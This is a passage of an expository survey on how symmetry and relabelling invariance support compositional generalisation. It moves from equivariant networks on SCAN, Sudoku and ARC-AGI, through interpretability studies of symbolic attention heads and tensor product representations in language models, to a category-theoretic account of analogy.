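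In *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* (2020), Gordon and colleagues proposed that this ability is a form of equivariance. Replacing "walk" with "jump" in a command should replace walking with jumping in the actions. They built this property into the layers of a recurrent network, which processes a command one word at a time. Its internal representation has a separate channel for each transformation in the group, as in a group convolution. Their group for verbs was the four cyclic shifts of four verbs, which is enough to take any verb to any other. The network generalised in the way that the standard ones had not.

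*Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) points out that the two SCAN tests that equivariance solves each need a group of only two elements, one for exchanging "jump" with another verb and one for exchanging "left" with "right". The paper therefore added "up" and "down" to the dataset, which raised the size of the groups to as many as eight. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) reused the network of Gordon and colleagues with eight verbs and about 130,000 weights. It also describes a later model by Lake and Baroni that does well on SCAN without built-in symmetry, because its training includes commands whose words don't have their usual meanings.

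Using one transformation for the whole command also limits how much a network can generalize from a single example. Shifting the four verbs turns "walk twice and run left" into only four commands, because both verbs must change together. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) describes a network that first identifies which word each action comes from, then translates that word equivariantly. The first step gives the same result when one interchangeable word replaces another. Each verb can therefore change separately, which gives 16 commands in this example. The number grows exponentially with the number of replaceable words.

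All these networks need a designer to specify which words are interchangeable. Akyürek and Andreas (2022), in *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, infer this from the data, and they transform the training examples instead of the network. Their theory describes a vocabulary by the type of each symbol and by which symbols mean the same, such as the word "yellow" and the yellow patches in a picture. They call a task compositional if this information is enough to decide whether an example is correct. For such a task, any replacement of symbols that preserves types and matching meanings turns a correct example into another correct one, because correctness depends on nothing else.

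Suppose an example consists of a picture with one yellow object and one green object, the question "How many yellow objects are there?", and the answer 1. Swapping yellow and green in both the picture and the question gives another correct example. Changing green to yellow but leaving yellow as it is gives an incorrect one, because the picture then has two yellow objects while the answer is still 1.

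The method has three steps:

1. A statistical alignment program finds which words tend to occur with which symbols in the other half of the example. Before this step, a separate network converts each picture into a grid of discrete codes.
2. Words that occur in the same context, such as "yellow" and "green" in otherwise identical questions, get the same type.
3. The program swaps pairs of words of the same type, together with their matching symbols, and adds the results to the training data.

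After training on these data, ordinary recurrent networks and Transformers set a new record on CLEVR-CoGenT, a test of answering questions about new combinations of colour and shape. On COGS, which requires translating sentences into logical formulas, they did about as well as specialised architectures.

The theorem by itself guarantees very little. Akyürek and Andreas note that every task is compositional in their sense if each symbol has its own type, but then no words can be swapped. The method helps only to the extent that words are interchangeable, and in natural language fewer are than it seems. "Blue" and "green" can be swapped in a question about coloured blocks but not in "feeling blue". The method also swaps only single symbols, so it never creates an example longer than those in the training set.

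### A Sudoku solver with interchangeable digits

Sudoku digits are interchangeable, so the puzzle is a good test for exact symmetry. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) starts from two existing networks, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model. Both apply the same small block of layers to a puzzle many times, improving a stored working state at each step. They use a separate learned vector for each digit, so they have to learn from examples that a 3 and a 7 play the same role.

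The new network stores a vector for every combination of cell and symbol. A 9×9 puzzle has 81 cells and ten symbols, counting the blank, which makes 810 vectors. Its design works as follows:

1. If a cell contains a digit, the entry for that digit is a learned vector, the same one for all nine digits. The cell's other entries are zero. The blank has a learned vector of its own, because it is not interchangeable with the digits.
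2. Attention over positions lets the 81 entries for one symbol exchange information. A 7 in one cell could rule out a 7 elsewhere in its row, for example.
3. Attention over symbols lets the ten entries in one cell exchange information. If eight digits are impossible there, the ninth could become certain.
4. A small network then processes each entry separately, with the same weights everywhere.
5. After the last repetition, a linear map gives each entry a score, and the highest-scoring symbol in each cell is the answer.

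Renaming the digits only reorders the slices of this table, and every step treats the slices alike, so the network's solution to the renamed puzzle is exactly its original solution with the digits renamed. Positions must not be interchangeable, because rows and columns matter, so the network also uses each cell's location. The extra dimension multiplies the computation needed for attention by roughly the number of symbols, which is practical for ten digits but would be impractical for a vocabulary of many thousands of words.

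Freinschlag and colleagues trained all three networks on 1,000 puzzles of size 9×9, with 1,000 altered copies of each, which could cover only a small part of the possible renamings of the digits. They then tested the networks on 422,786 new 9×9 puzzles and, without further training, on other grid sizes. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each network solved completely.

| Network | 4×4 | 9×9 | 16×16 | 25×25 |
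|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 0 | 63.5 | cannot run | cannot run |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 0 | 71.9 | cannot run | cannot run |
| Symbol-equivariant model | 95.5 | 93.7 | 0 | 0 |

The older networks cannot run on the larger grids because they have no vectors for the digits above 9. The symbol-equivariant model can, because it uses the same vector for every digit. It solved none of the larger puzzles, but it filled in 52 percent of the empty cells correctly on 16×16 grids and 31 percent on 25×25 grids, where random guessing would get about 6 and 4 percent. Symbol symmetry lets the network handle the extra digits, but it gives the network no information about the larger boxes or the longer chains of deduction in these puzzles.

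The advantage on 9×9 puzzles is harder to attribute to the symmetry. When Freinschlag and colleagues gave each digit its own starting vector, which removes the guarantee of symmetry, the network still solved 89.7 percent of the puzzles. Enforcing the symmetry accounts for 4 points of the network's 22-point lead over the Tiny Recursive Model. The other 18 points come from other design features, including the table of cells and symbols and the attention over symbols, which may make the symmetry easier to learn when it is not enforced.

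Training settings unrelated to symmetry also had large effects. With the Tiny Recursive Model's settings, the symbol-equivariant model solved only 68.4 percent, while one version of the Tiny Recursive Model solved 79.4 percent. With the symbol-equivariant model's settings, the Tiny Recursive Model solved none. Its developer had also reported 87.4 percent for a variant that mixes information between cells without attention, but that variant works for only one grid size, so it is a strong competitor only on 9×9 puzzles. The result on 4×4 puzzles is the best evidence for transfer, but its cause is also uncertain because the researchers tested the version without exact symmetry only on 9×9 puzzles and mazes.

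Symbol symmetry is wrong for mazes, because the symbols for walls, open paths, the start and the end mean different things, and swapping walls with the start makes the maze meaningless. The network solved no mazes with the symmetry enforced, but it solved 88.8 percent with a separate vector for each symbol, compared with 85.3 percent for the Tiny Recursive Model. The architecture therefore performs well even without symbol symmetry.

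### Puzzles whose rules are new each time

François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. Unlike Sudoku, it has a different rule for each puzzle. A solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing an input and the output that a hidden rule produces from it, and then has two attempts to produce the exact output for a new input. The grids use up to ten colours and are at most 30 cells wide and high. A second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025 and has rules that combine more steps.

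Renaming the colours throughout a puzzle gives an equally good puzzle, but the puzzle's rule may still name particular colours, such as "paint every red shape blue". The networks that Freinschlag and colleagues compared store a learned vector for each puzzle, which has to record the puzzle's rule. In the symbol-equivariant model, this vector starts out the same for every colour, but training can make it differ between colours. The symmetry is therefore exact only at the start, and the network can break it when a rule treats colours differently.

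The symbol-equivariant model solved 45.3 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and the Tiny Recursive Model solved 44.6 percent. With 400 puzzles, the difference is well within the margin of error. But the Tiny Recursive Model trained on about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, many of them with renamed colours, while the symbol-equivariant model needed only the eight rotations and reflections. The symbol-equivariant model also has 2 million weights instead of 7 million. Built-in symmetry thus replaced most of the augmentation without improving the score. When the researchers gave the Tiny Recursive Model the same training settings and size as the symbol-equivariant model, its score fell to 32.3 percent, so at that scale the new architecture scored about 13 points higher.

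### CompressARC

Liao and Gu (2025) reduced the training data much further in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. Their system, CompressARC, has 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains only on that puzzle for about 20 minutes.

The method rests on the idea that the shortest description of a puzzle probably captures its rule. If a short program can print all the known grids, it will probably fill the missing one in the same way. Searching through all programs is impossible, so CompressARC approximates the search with a network:

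1. The network receives random noise and turns it into probabilities for the colour of every cell in every grid, including the missing answer.
2. The loss adds two quantities. One measures how much information the noise has come to carry, and the other measures how much extra information would be necessary to correct the network's errors on the known grids.
3. Training adjusts the weights and the noise to reduce the total over 2,000 steps. The missing grid does not affect the loss, so the network is free to fill it in.
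4. The answers that the network produces most often during training become its two guesses.

Liao and Gu do not count the information in the weights themselves, an omission they call "somewhat reckless", so the total only approximates the length of a description.

The network is equivariant to permutations of the colours and of the example pairs, and to rotations and reflections of the grids. Black is left out of the colour permutations because it usually marks the background. The network keeps tables of different shapes, such as one with an entry for each colour and another with an entry for each colour in each cell. It passes information between them by averaging over colours, cells or examples, and by copying an average back to every entry. This extends the layer with two weights to several kinds of symmetry at once.

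An equivariant network cannot by itself treat red differently from blue. CompressARC uses the noise to distinguish between them, and each such distinction adds to the loss. In one puzzle, the colour of a box depends on whether it is at the top, bottom, left or right of the grid. There are 24 ways to match four colours with four directions, so recording the right one takes at least log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. After training, Liao and Gu found this matching in a table of directions and colours. Three other tables also held information, and the remaining 14 held none. A person could read the rule from those few tables, although the designers had chosen in advance which tables the network would have.

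CompressARC solved 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75 percent of the easier training puzzles. It could complete patterns, crop grids and connect dots with lines, but it could not count or plan ahead. It could not match one colour with another, perhaps because none of its tables has two axes for colour. It also failed at puzzles that require rotating or reflecting a shape. The network is equivariant to rotations and reflections of the whole puzzle, but this does not give it an operation for rotating or reflecting one object inside a grid.

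Liao and Gu compared CompressARC with a U-Net, a standard convolutional network for images, which was also trained on one puzzle at a time and solved 0.75 percent of them. The U-Net lacked the symmetries, the compression objective and the layers that Liao and Gu designed for these puzzles, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these three differences. Augmentation with random transformations lowered the U-Net's score on the training puzzles from 2.5 to 1 percent. A clean test would remove only the symmetries and keep the compression objective and the special layers.

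Results from a network without built-in colour symmetry make that symmetry look less important. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) used a Vision Transformer, an ordinary Transformer that processes an image in small patches. It trained the network on each new puzzle's examples, along with rotated and reflected copies and ten renamings of the colours. Without any earlier training, the network solved 26.4 percent of the evaluation puzzles, more than CompressARC, though with 18 million weights. With earlier training on 400 other puzzles it reached 54.5 percent, and a combination of several models reached 60.4 percent, about the average human score.

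| System | Weights | Treatment of colours | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | Interchangeable by design | 20% | not reported |
| Symbol-equivariant model | 2 million | Interchangeable at the start of training | 45.3% | 7.1% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | Learned from augmented copies | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | Learned from augmented copies | 40.3% | 5.0% |
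| Vision Transformer | 18 million | Learned from ten renamings per new puzzle | 54.5% | 8.3% |

Every system with scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 did far worse on the second, whether or not it had built-in symmetry. Treating colours as interchangeable does not help a network combine several steps into one rule, which is the main difficulty of ARC-AGI-2.

### General models on the same puzzles

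Large general-purpose models have overtaken all these specialised systems. They typically receive the grids as text, in which each colour is an ordinary symbol with its own learned vector. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) surveyed results up to February 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think led with over 96 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, costing about 14 dollars per puzzle on the harder version.

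Vahdati and colleagues found that scores dropped from the first version of ARC-AGI to the second for every kind of system. The leading general models had narrowed the gap, but only by spending far more on each puzzle. In a 2025 competition that limited computation, the best system solved 24 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

The leading systems solve abstract puzzles at a high level without a colour symmetry in their layers. Their scores are weak evidence about whether the symmetry is useful, because these general models differ from the small ones in almost everything else, including their size, the text they trained on and the computation they use on each puzzle. Nobody has compared two large models that differ only in whether they have the symmetry. Results from the small models suggest that the benefit would be mainly in efficiency, since the symbol-equivariant model matched the model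 it was compared with while using fewer weights and far fewer augmented copies.

A general model can also score highly without treating the colours as interchangeable. It might solve a puzzle in red and blue but fail the same puzzle in pink and grey. The direct check is to rename the colours, run the model again and see whether the colours in its answer change to match.

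## How language models learn to ignore which symbol is which

An ordinary language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores a separate learned vector for each one. Nothing in its layers makes symbols interchangeable. Networks with built-in relabelling symmetry treat a new symbol like an old one by design, but a language model can only learn to do this from its training text. Several groups have looked inside trained models to find out whether they have learned it.

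The usual test reuses the patterns that Marcus played to infants. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, prompts of this form:

```
iac    ilege  iac
ptest  yi     ptest
ks     ixe    ?
```

The model has to supply the missing token. Both complete lines follow the rule ABA, so the answer is "ks". Under the rule ABB it would be "ixe". The tokens are random and no two lines share a token, so associations between particular words do not help. The model got 95 percent of these prompts right.

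### Attention heads

Each layer of a Transformer contains many attention heads. A head uses three learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from the internal representation at each position. It scores the current position and each earlier one by the dot product of the current position's query with that position's key, then uses the scores to average the values. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine what it copies. The layer adds the result to the internal representation at the current position, where later layers can use it.

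The best-known example is the induction head, which continues literal repetitions. After A B C A B, the likely next token is C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, explains how two kinds of head produce this answer in a small model. A head in the first layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of C records a B. The last token is B, and a head in the second layer has a query that matches positions recording a B, so it attends to C. This circuit cannot complete the third line of the puzzle above, because "ixe" has not occurred before and there is no earlier continuation to copy.

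### From tokens to roles and back

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the puzzle in three stages, each carried out by different heads.

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, act at the third token of each complete line. The query of the second "iac" matches the key of the first "iac" because the tokens are the same. The value that the head copies carries the position of the match within the line and leaves out the token's identity. The output therefore amounts to "same as the first", which is role A. In an ABB line the match is with the second token, and the output is role B.
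2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third token of each complete line, where the first stage has recorded the roles, and predict the role of the missing token.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the token in the unfinished line that has the predicted role, and copy it.

Consistently renaming the tokens changes the queries and keys in the first stage, but not which of them match. If the heads work exactly as described, their output is invariant to renaming. The final answer is equivariant because the retrieval heads return whatever token is now in the right position.

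### Swapping activations between prompts

Yang and colleagues tested this account with causal mediation analysis, which copies activations from one prompt into the model's processing of another. Three prompts built from the same tokens show how it works.

| Complete lines | Unfinished line | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ABA | ks |
| ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ABB | ks |
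| iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ABA | ixe |

The prompts in the top two rows have the same answer, but "ks" has role A in one and role B in the other. Suppose we run the model on the ABB prompt, record the output of one head, and insert it while the model processes the ABA prompt in the top row. If the head carries the token "ks", the answer should not change. If it carries the role, the model should now complete the top prompt by the rule ABB and answer "ixe", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. Copying from the bottom row instead tests whether the head carries the token, since that prompt has the same rule as the top row but a different answer.

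The causal mediation score measures how far a swap moves the model towards the predicted answer. If L is the raw score that the model gives a possible next token, and L′ is that score after the swap, then

s = [L′(ixe) − L′(ks)] − [L(ixe) − L(ks)].

The effects appeared where the account predicts. Swapping roles had an effect in early layers at the third token of each complete line, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Swapping tokens did so in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. Only a small share of the model's 5,120 heads had significant scores, at a threshold that kept the chance of any false positive below 5 percent.

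Yang and colleagues also removed attention heads to test whether the model relies on them. When they removed the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, or random heads, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result.

### What the heads encode

A swap shows that a head affects the answer in the expected way, but the head may still carry other information. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the heads' outputs across prompts, some with answers in the same role and some with the same answer token. The outputs of the abstraction heads and the symbolic induction heads were similar mainly when the role was the same, and those of the retrieval heads mainly when the token was the same. But the outputs that grouped by role also grouped more weakly by token, so they still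 contained some information about the specific symbols.

Part of the output might still represent the role independently of the token. Yang and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to tell ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs for one set of tokens, then testing it on a set with no tokens in common. It was right more than 98 percent of the time. This shows that the outputs contain an invariant code for the rule, although later layers might also use the information about tokens.

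The queries, keys and values mostly fit the account as well. In the abstraction heads, the queries mainly encoded the token and the values mainly encoded the role, while the reverse was true in the retrieval heads. A test with the four-token rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC showed that the queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads mainly encoded the position within a line. If these heads simply copied literal induction, they would instead match each position by the role just before it.

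### Other models and tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the swaps on twelve more models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models solved the task almost perfectly with ten examples, and all had significant heads of each type, arranged in the same order. The four GPT-2 models did badly on the task and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. Size alone probably does not explain the difference, since the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 is listed at 2 billion.

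The three stages also appeared in letter-string analogies, which use the next or previous letter of the alphabet, and in verbal analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. Heads that mattered for ABA and ABB tended to matter for letter strings too, but the correlations involving verbal analogies were lower, and some were negative. The models seem to use a similar strategy across these tasks, but not always the same heads.

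The examples in a prompt seem to activate this machinery rather than create it. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel traced the three stages in three model families while varying the number of examples. The circuit was present and working well before the models became accurate, and the causal contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Copying activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17 to 88 percent with one example, and from 1 to 56 percent with none. Wessel reports in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* that copying activations from the middle stage worked even between prompts with no tokens in common.

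### What makes a network learn roles

Large language models differ from one another in too many ways for comparisons between them to show why the heads develop. Small networks are easier to control, and *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract pattern. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on a shorter version of the puzzle, with one complete line and one unfinished line. They varied the training data and the architecture separately.

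They averaged the internal representation at the third token over many ABA prompts, and again over many ABB prompts. On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the first average and added the second at every layer. Their main measure, the flip rate, is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the answer for the opposite rule. If the flip rate is high, one fixed change to the internal representation switches the rule whatever the tokens are.

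In this part of the study, Li and Webb trained Transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 and varied four properties of the training data.

| Property of the training data | Least diverse | Flip rate | Most diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of symbols that only ever have one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |
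| Number of symbols | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 symbols | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The network trained on 200 prompts failed at the task itself. This is the least surprising result, because those prompts could contain at most 800 of the 10,000 symbols, so most symbols in a new prompt had never occurred in training. The other rows are more informative because those networks solved new prompts of the kind they had trained on. They could do so by relying on which symbols tend to appear in which role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, networks trained on 100 symbols with fixed roles failed, but those trained on larger vocabularies succeeded regardless of how many symbols had fixed roles in training.

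A network can also move from such a shortcut to a more abstract solution. With 50 or 100 symbols, the network's flip rate was low when it first became accurate but rose sharply after much more training. A much smaller network, with half a million parameters instead of 86 million, seems to have skipped the shortcut. With 50 symbols, its flip rate was 96 percent when it first became accurate, versus 0 percent for the larger one. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity to learn the statistical shortcut.

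Architecture made much less difference. They removed three features of the Transformer that might favour abstraction, one at a time:

- Giving each position its own weights in the part of the layer that follows attention left the flip rate at 100 percent.
- Using one matrix for queries, keys and values also left it at 100 percent.
- Replacing the dot product with a small learned network lowered it to about 90 percent.

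A plain network without attention reached 100 percent in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps to solve the task. In a second task, the network had to give the attribute paired with a name (after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the answer is "tall"). Networks with and without attention both reached 100 percent on this task.

These architectures trained on five million prompts with 10,000 symbols. Architecture may matter more when data is scarce. Mitchell and Bowers's network, which had relabelling symmetry built in, sorted sequences of new words after training on 32 sequences. Li and Webb drew their test symbols from the training vocabulary, so the invariance their networks learned applies to new combinations of familiar symbols.

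The small Transformers also reproduced only part of the circuit found in large models. They developed symbol abstraction heads but not symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, they stored the two tokens of the unfinished line in separate parts of the internal representation, and the later layers rotated these parts according to the rule to bring the right token to the output. Li and Webb think the rest of the circuit may develop only with more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. The network without attention has no heads, and how it processes roles is an open question.

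### Products of roles and fillers

A model that separates roles from tokens must also record which token has which role. Adding up one vector per word does not do this. If "cats" has the vector (1, 2) and "dogs" has (3, 1), then, ignoring the verb, the sum is (4, 3) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations, introduced in the 1980s, solve this by multiplying. Each element of a structure is a filler, each position is a role, and each has its own vector. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table containing every number in f multiplied by every number in r. If "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1), the tables for the two sentences are as follows:

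```
cats chase dogs      dogs chase cats
    1  3                 3  1
    2  1                 1  2
```

Each table is the sum of two products, and here each column holds the filler of one role. With longer role vectors the pattern is harder to see, but as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others, a linear calculation can still recover every filler.

Such a code is equivariant to renaming. If the filler vectors are also linearly independent, some matrix maps each symbol's vector to the vector of its new name. Applying that matrix to the filler side of the sum, with the role side unchanged, gives the code for the renamed sentence.

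McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at codes of this form unaided. Their procedure, DISCOVER, approximates an internal representation E by

E ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where W is a matrix and b a fixed vector. It has three steps:

1. The researchers choose a set of roles, such as first, second and third place in a list.
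2. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula matches the network's internal representations as closely as possible.
3. The researchers put the formula's output into the network in place of its own internal representations, and count how often it still gives the right answer.

For a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, the formula worked almost perfectly when each letter's role was its distance from both ends of the list. Even in the worst of ten runs, the network got 99.98 percent of the answers right. The formula matched poorly when roles counted only from the left or when every letter had the same role.

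The largest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. McCoy and colleagues replaced the internal representation of every input token that varied between prompts, in all 25 layers, and let the model generate its answer from the replacements. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

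They then edited the internal representations by subtracting one role-filler product and adding another, which should change one element of the input and leave the rest unchanged. For example, replacing the 3 with an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8 percent of the time. Edits can also change roles. After an edit moved "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model processed the sentence as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 percent.

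When the researchers edited only a token's own internal representation, they could change its filler almost as well as when they also edited the tokens after it. Changing its role worked much less well unless they edited those later tokens too. A token's identity therefore seems to stay mostly in its own representation, while information about structure spreads through the sentence.

### Does the method find only what the researchers put in?

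DISCOVER can only test roles that researchers propose. In arithmetic, the roles specify a digit's place in the expression, whether it is negative and which operators came before it, so the formula already contains much of the analysis of the problem. McCoy and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to test how a network encodes a structure without also having to discover which structure it encodes. They point out that a sum of products can fit only a narrow range of codes, so success is not guaranteed.

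The results do not support the idea that formulas with more roles fit better simply because they have more adjustable numbers. For the letter lists, 21 roles based on distance from both ends beat 729 roles based on neighbouring letters. The edits to sentences depend on grammar and not only on word position, though less cleanly for some sentences than for others. McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits that both move an adjective from the fifth word to the eighth, but between different grammatical positions. Each edit worked at least 94 percent of the time on the kind of sentence it was meant for, and between 0 and 61 percent of the time on the other kind.

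A more serious problem is that the formula could store an unrelated vector for every pairing of a role and a filler, and so fit well even if the network had no general way of combining them. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial network that encoded each pairing as an arbitrary vector. DISCOVER matched it almost perfectly on the pairings it had trained on, but failed completely on pairings left out. On an artificial network built from true products of role and filler vectors, DISCOVER succeeded on both.

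They therefore tested DISCOVER on the real networks using pairings left out of training. It did much better than guessing for nearly all of them, including GPT-OSS-20b on five of its six tasks. The exception was arithmetic, so evidence for a general rule of combination is missing there, even though replacing the model's internal representations had worked well. DISCOVER also needed a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than necessary. For three of the language models, accuracy on new pairings was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 percent with it.

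McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the network's internal representation of the full stop at its end. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, the decoder reconstructed 71 percent of sentences correctly from the real representations and 96 percent from the approximations produced by DISCOVER's formula. The researchers conclude that the network has an imprecise version of the structure, which the formula cleans up. But the formula also receives every word and its role as input, so it may restore details that the network had lost.

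Both groups accept that the symbolic structure is approximate. Yang and colleagues suggest that the leftover information about tokens might help explain content effects, in which people and language models reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same. McCoy and colleagues take the failed edits as a sign that the model does not handle its internal symbols exactly as a true symbol system would. They also note that a simple program could solve every task they studied, whereas most uses of language mix rules with exceptions and statistical judgement.

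A network with a systematic code will not necessarily handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues withheld pairings only from DISCOVER, and the networks had trained without that restriction. When other researchers withheld combinations from networks during training, the networks often performed poorly. For example, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may organise the internal representations of only the combinations in the training data.

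## Category theory and maps between whole domains

A consistent renaming of symbols has an inverse, because renaming them back restores the original. Most relations in an analogy have no inverse. For example, the step from a body to the centre of its orbit leads from Mars to the sun, from Venus to the sun, and from the sun to itself, so knowing that the step ended at the sun doesn't reveal where it began. Many steps in computation also have no inverse. A program that searches for the shortest route compares several routes and keeps only the best. Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite path-finding as a reason why networks that imitate algorithms need a broader theory than group theory.

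Two domains also need not share a group. Suppose a description of the solar system covers only the sun, Mars and Venus, and records that the sun and each planet attract each other, that the sun outweighs each planet, and that each planet revolves around the sun. Swapping Mars and Venus leaves all of this true, so the description has two symmetries, the swap and doing nothing. The matching description of a hydrogen atom, with one nucleus and one electron, has only one symmetry, doing nothing. The months could be paired one-to-one with the notes because both cycles had twelve members and the same symmetries. Three bodies cannot be paired this way with two particles, but the analogy is still easy to follow.

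### Categories, functors and a commuting square

Category theory, which began in topology, drops the requirement that every transformation have an inverse. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and it meets three conditions:

- If one arrow ends at the object where another begins, the two combine into a single arrow.
- The bracketing of a long combination makes no difference.
- Every object has an identity arrow, which changes nothing when combined with another arrow.

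A group is a category with one object in which every arrow has an inverse. If some arrows lack inverses, the one-object category is a monoid but not a group. The actions of an agent that can eat an apple or walk into a wall are an example.

The orbit example needs a category with one object, "body", and two arrows, the identity and an arrow c that means "go to the centre of the orbit". Going to the centre twice has the same result as going once, so c combined with itself is c, and no arrow undoes c.

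A functor is a map from one category to another. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it preserves identities and composition, so F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f), where g∘f means "first f, then g". A functor can turn an abstract pattern into a concrete case. For example, suppose a pattern includes an object "body" and an arrow c from "body" to itself. One functor sends "body" to the set {sun, Mars, Venus} and c to the function that takes all three to the sun. Another sends "body" to {nucleus, electron} and c to the function that takes both to the nucleus.

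A natural transformation compares two functors of this kind. It supplies a map for each object, which here means a single map α from the three bodies to the two particles. The maps form a square with the bodies at both upper corners and the particles at both lower corners. The upper edge is the step to the centre in the solar system, the lower edge is the same step in the atom, and both sides are α. The square commutes if going across and then down always gives the same result as going down and then across. If α sends the sun to the nucleus and both planets to the electron, both routes from Mars end at the nucleus, one through the sun and the other through the electron. If α instead sent the sun to the electron and the planets to the nucleus, going across first would end at the electron and going down first would end at the nucleus, so the square would not commute.

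There are eight maps from three bodies to two particles, and the square commutes for four of them. The sun is its own centre, so it must map to a particle that is its own centre, which is the nucleus. Each planet can map to either particle, so other relations are needed to determine where the planets go.

The condition is α(c(x)) = c(α(x)), where the c on the left acts on bodies and the c on the right acts on particles. This is the equivariance equation, with α in place of f and c in place of g. When the one-object category is a group, a functor from it to sets is a group action. A functor from it to vector spaces is a group representation, as Mašulović (2026) points out in *Coalgebras for categorical deep learning*. The natural transformations between such functors are exactly the equivariant maps, so every equivariant layer is a natural transformation.

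### Analogies as functors

Ott and Jäkel (2025), in *Types of Relations*, treat each domain as a category and define an analogy as a functor between two such categories. They follow Gentner's structure-mapping theory in putting relations first. The objects in their solar system category are the set of entities, the set of truth values (true and false), a set with a single element, and sets built from these three, such as the set of pairs of entities. An arrow from the single-element set to the entities picks out one entity, such as the sun. A relation such as "attracts" is an arrow from pairs to truth values. Facts are compositions of arrows. For example, picking out the pair (sun, Mars) and then applying "attracts" gives "true". A functor preserves composition, so if it sends this pair to (nucleus, electron) and "attracts" to "attracts", the nucleus must attract the electron too.

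The definition of a functor is too weak to capture analogy by itself. For example, a functor can send every object of the solar system to a single object of the atom and every arrow to that object's identity, which gives no comparison between the two. Ott and Jäkel therefore require an analogy to send true to true, false to false, pairs to pairs, and sets of relations to sets of relations, and to send different objects to different objects.

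These conditions still allow some odd matches between simple facts. For example, someone could map the atom to the solar system backwards, with the electron as the sun and the nucleus as Mars, if they also exchange "revolves around" and "is more massive than".

| Statement about the atom | Its image in the solar system | Truth values |
|---|---|---|
| The nucleus attracts the electron | Mars attracts the sun | true, true |
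| The electron revolves around the nucleus | The sun is more massive than Mars | true, true |
| The nucleus is more massive than the electron | Mars revolves around the sun | true, true |
| Attraction causes the electron to revolve around the nucleus | Attraction causes the sun to be more massive than Mars | true, false |

Only the statement about causes rules out this mapping. Gentner's preference for connected systems of relations becomes a yes-or-no test here. To state this test, Ott and Jäkel treat sets of relations as objects in each category, so that an arrow such as "causes" can take relations as inputs.

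A functor also cannot send the electron to both planets, because it sends each arrow to exactly one arrow. The electron can map to either Mars or Venus, so there are at least two equally good analogies from the atom to the solar system. A functor from the solar system to the atom, however, can send both planets to the electron.

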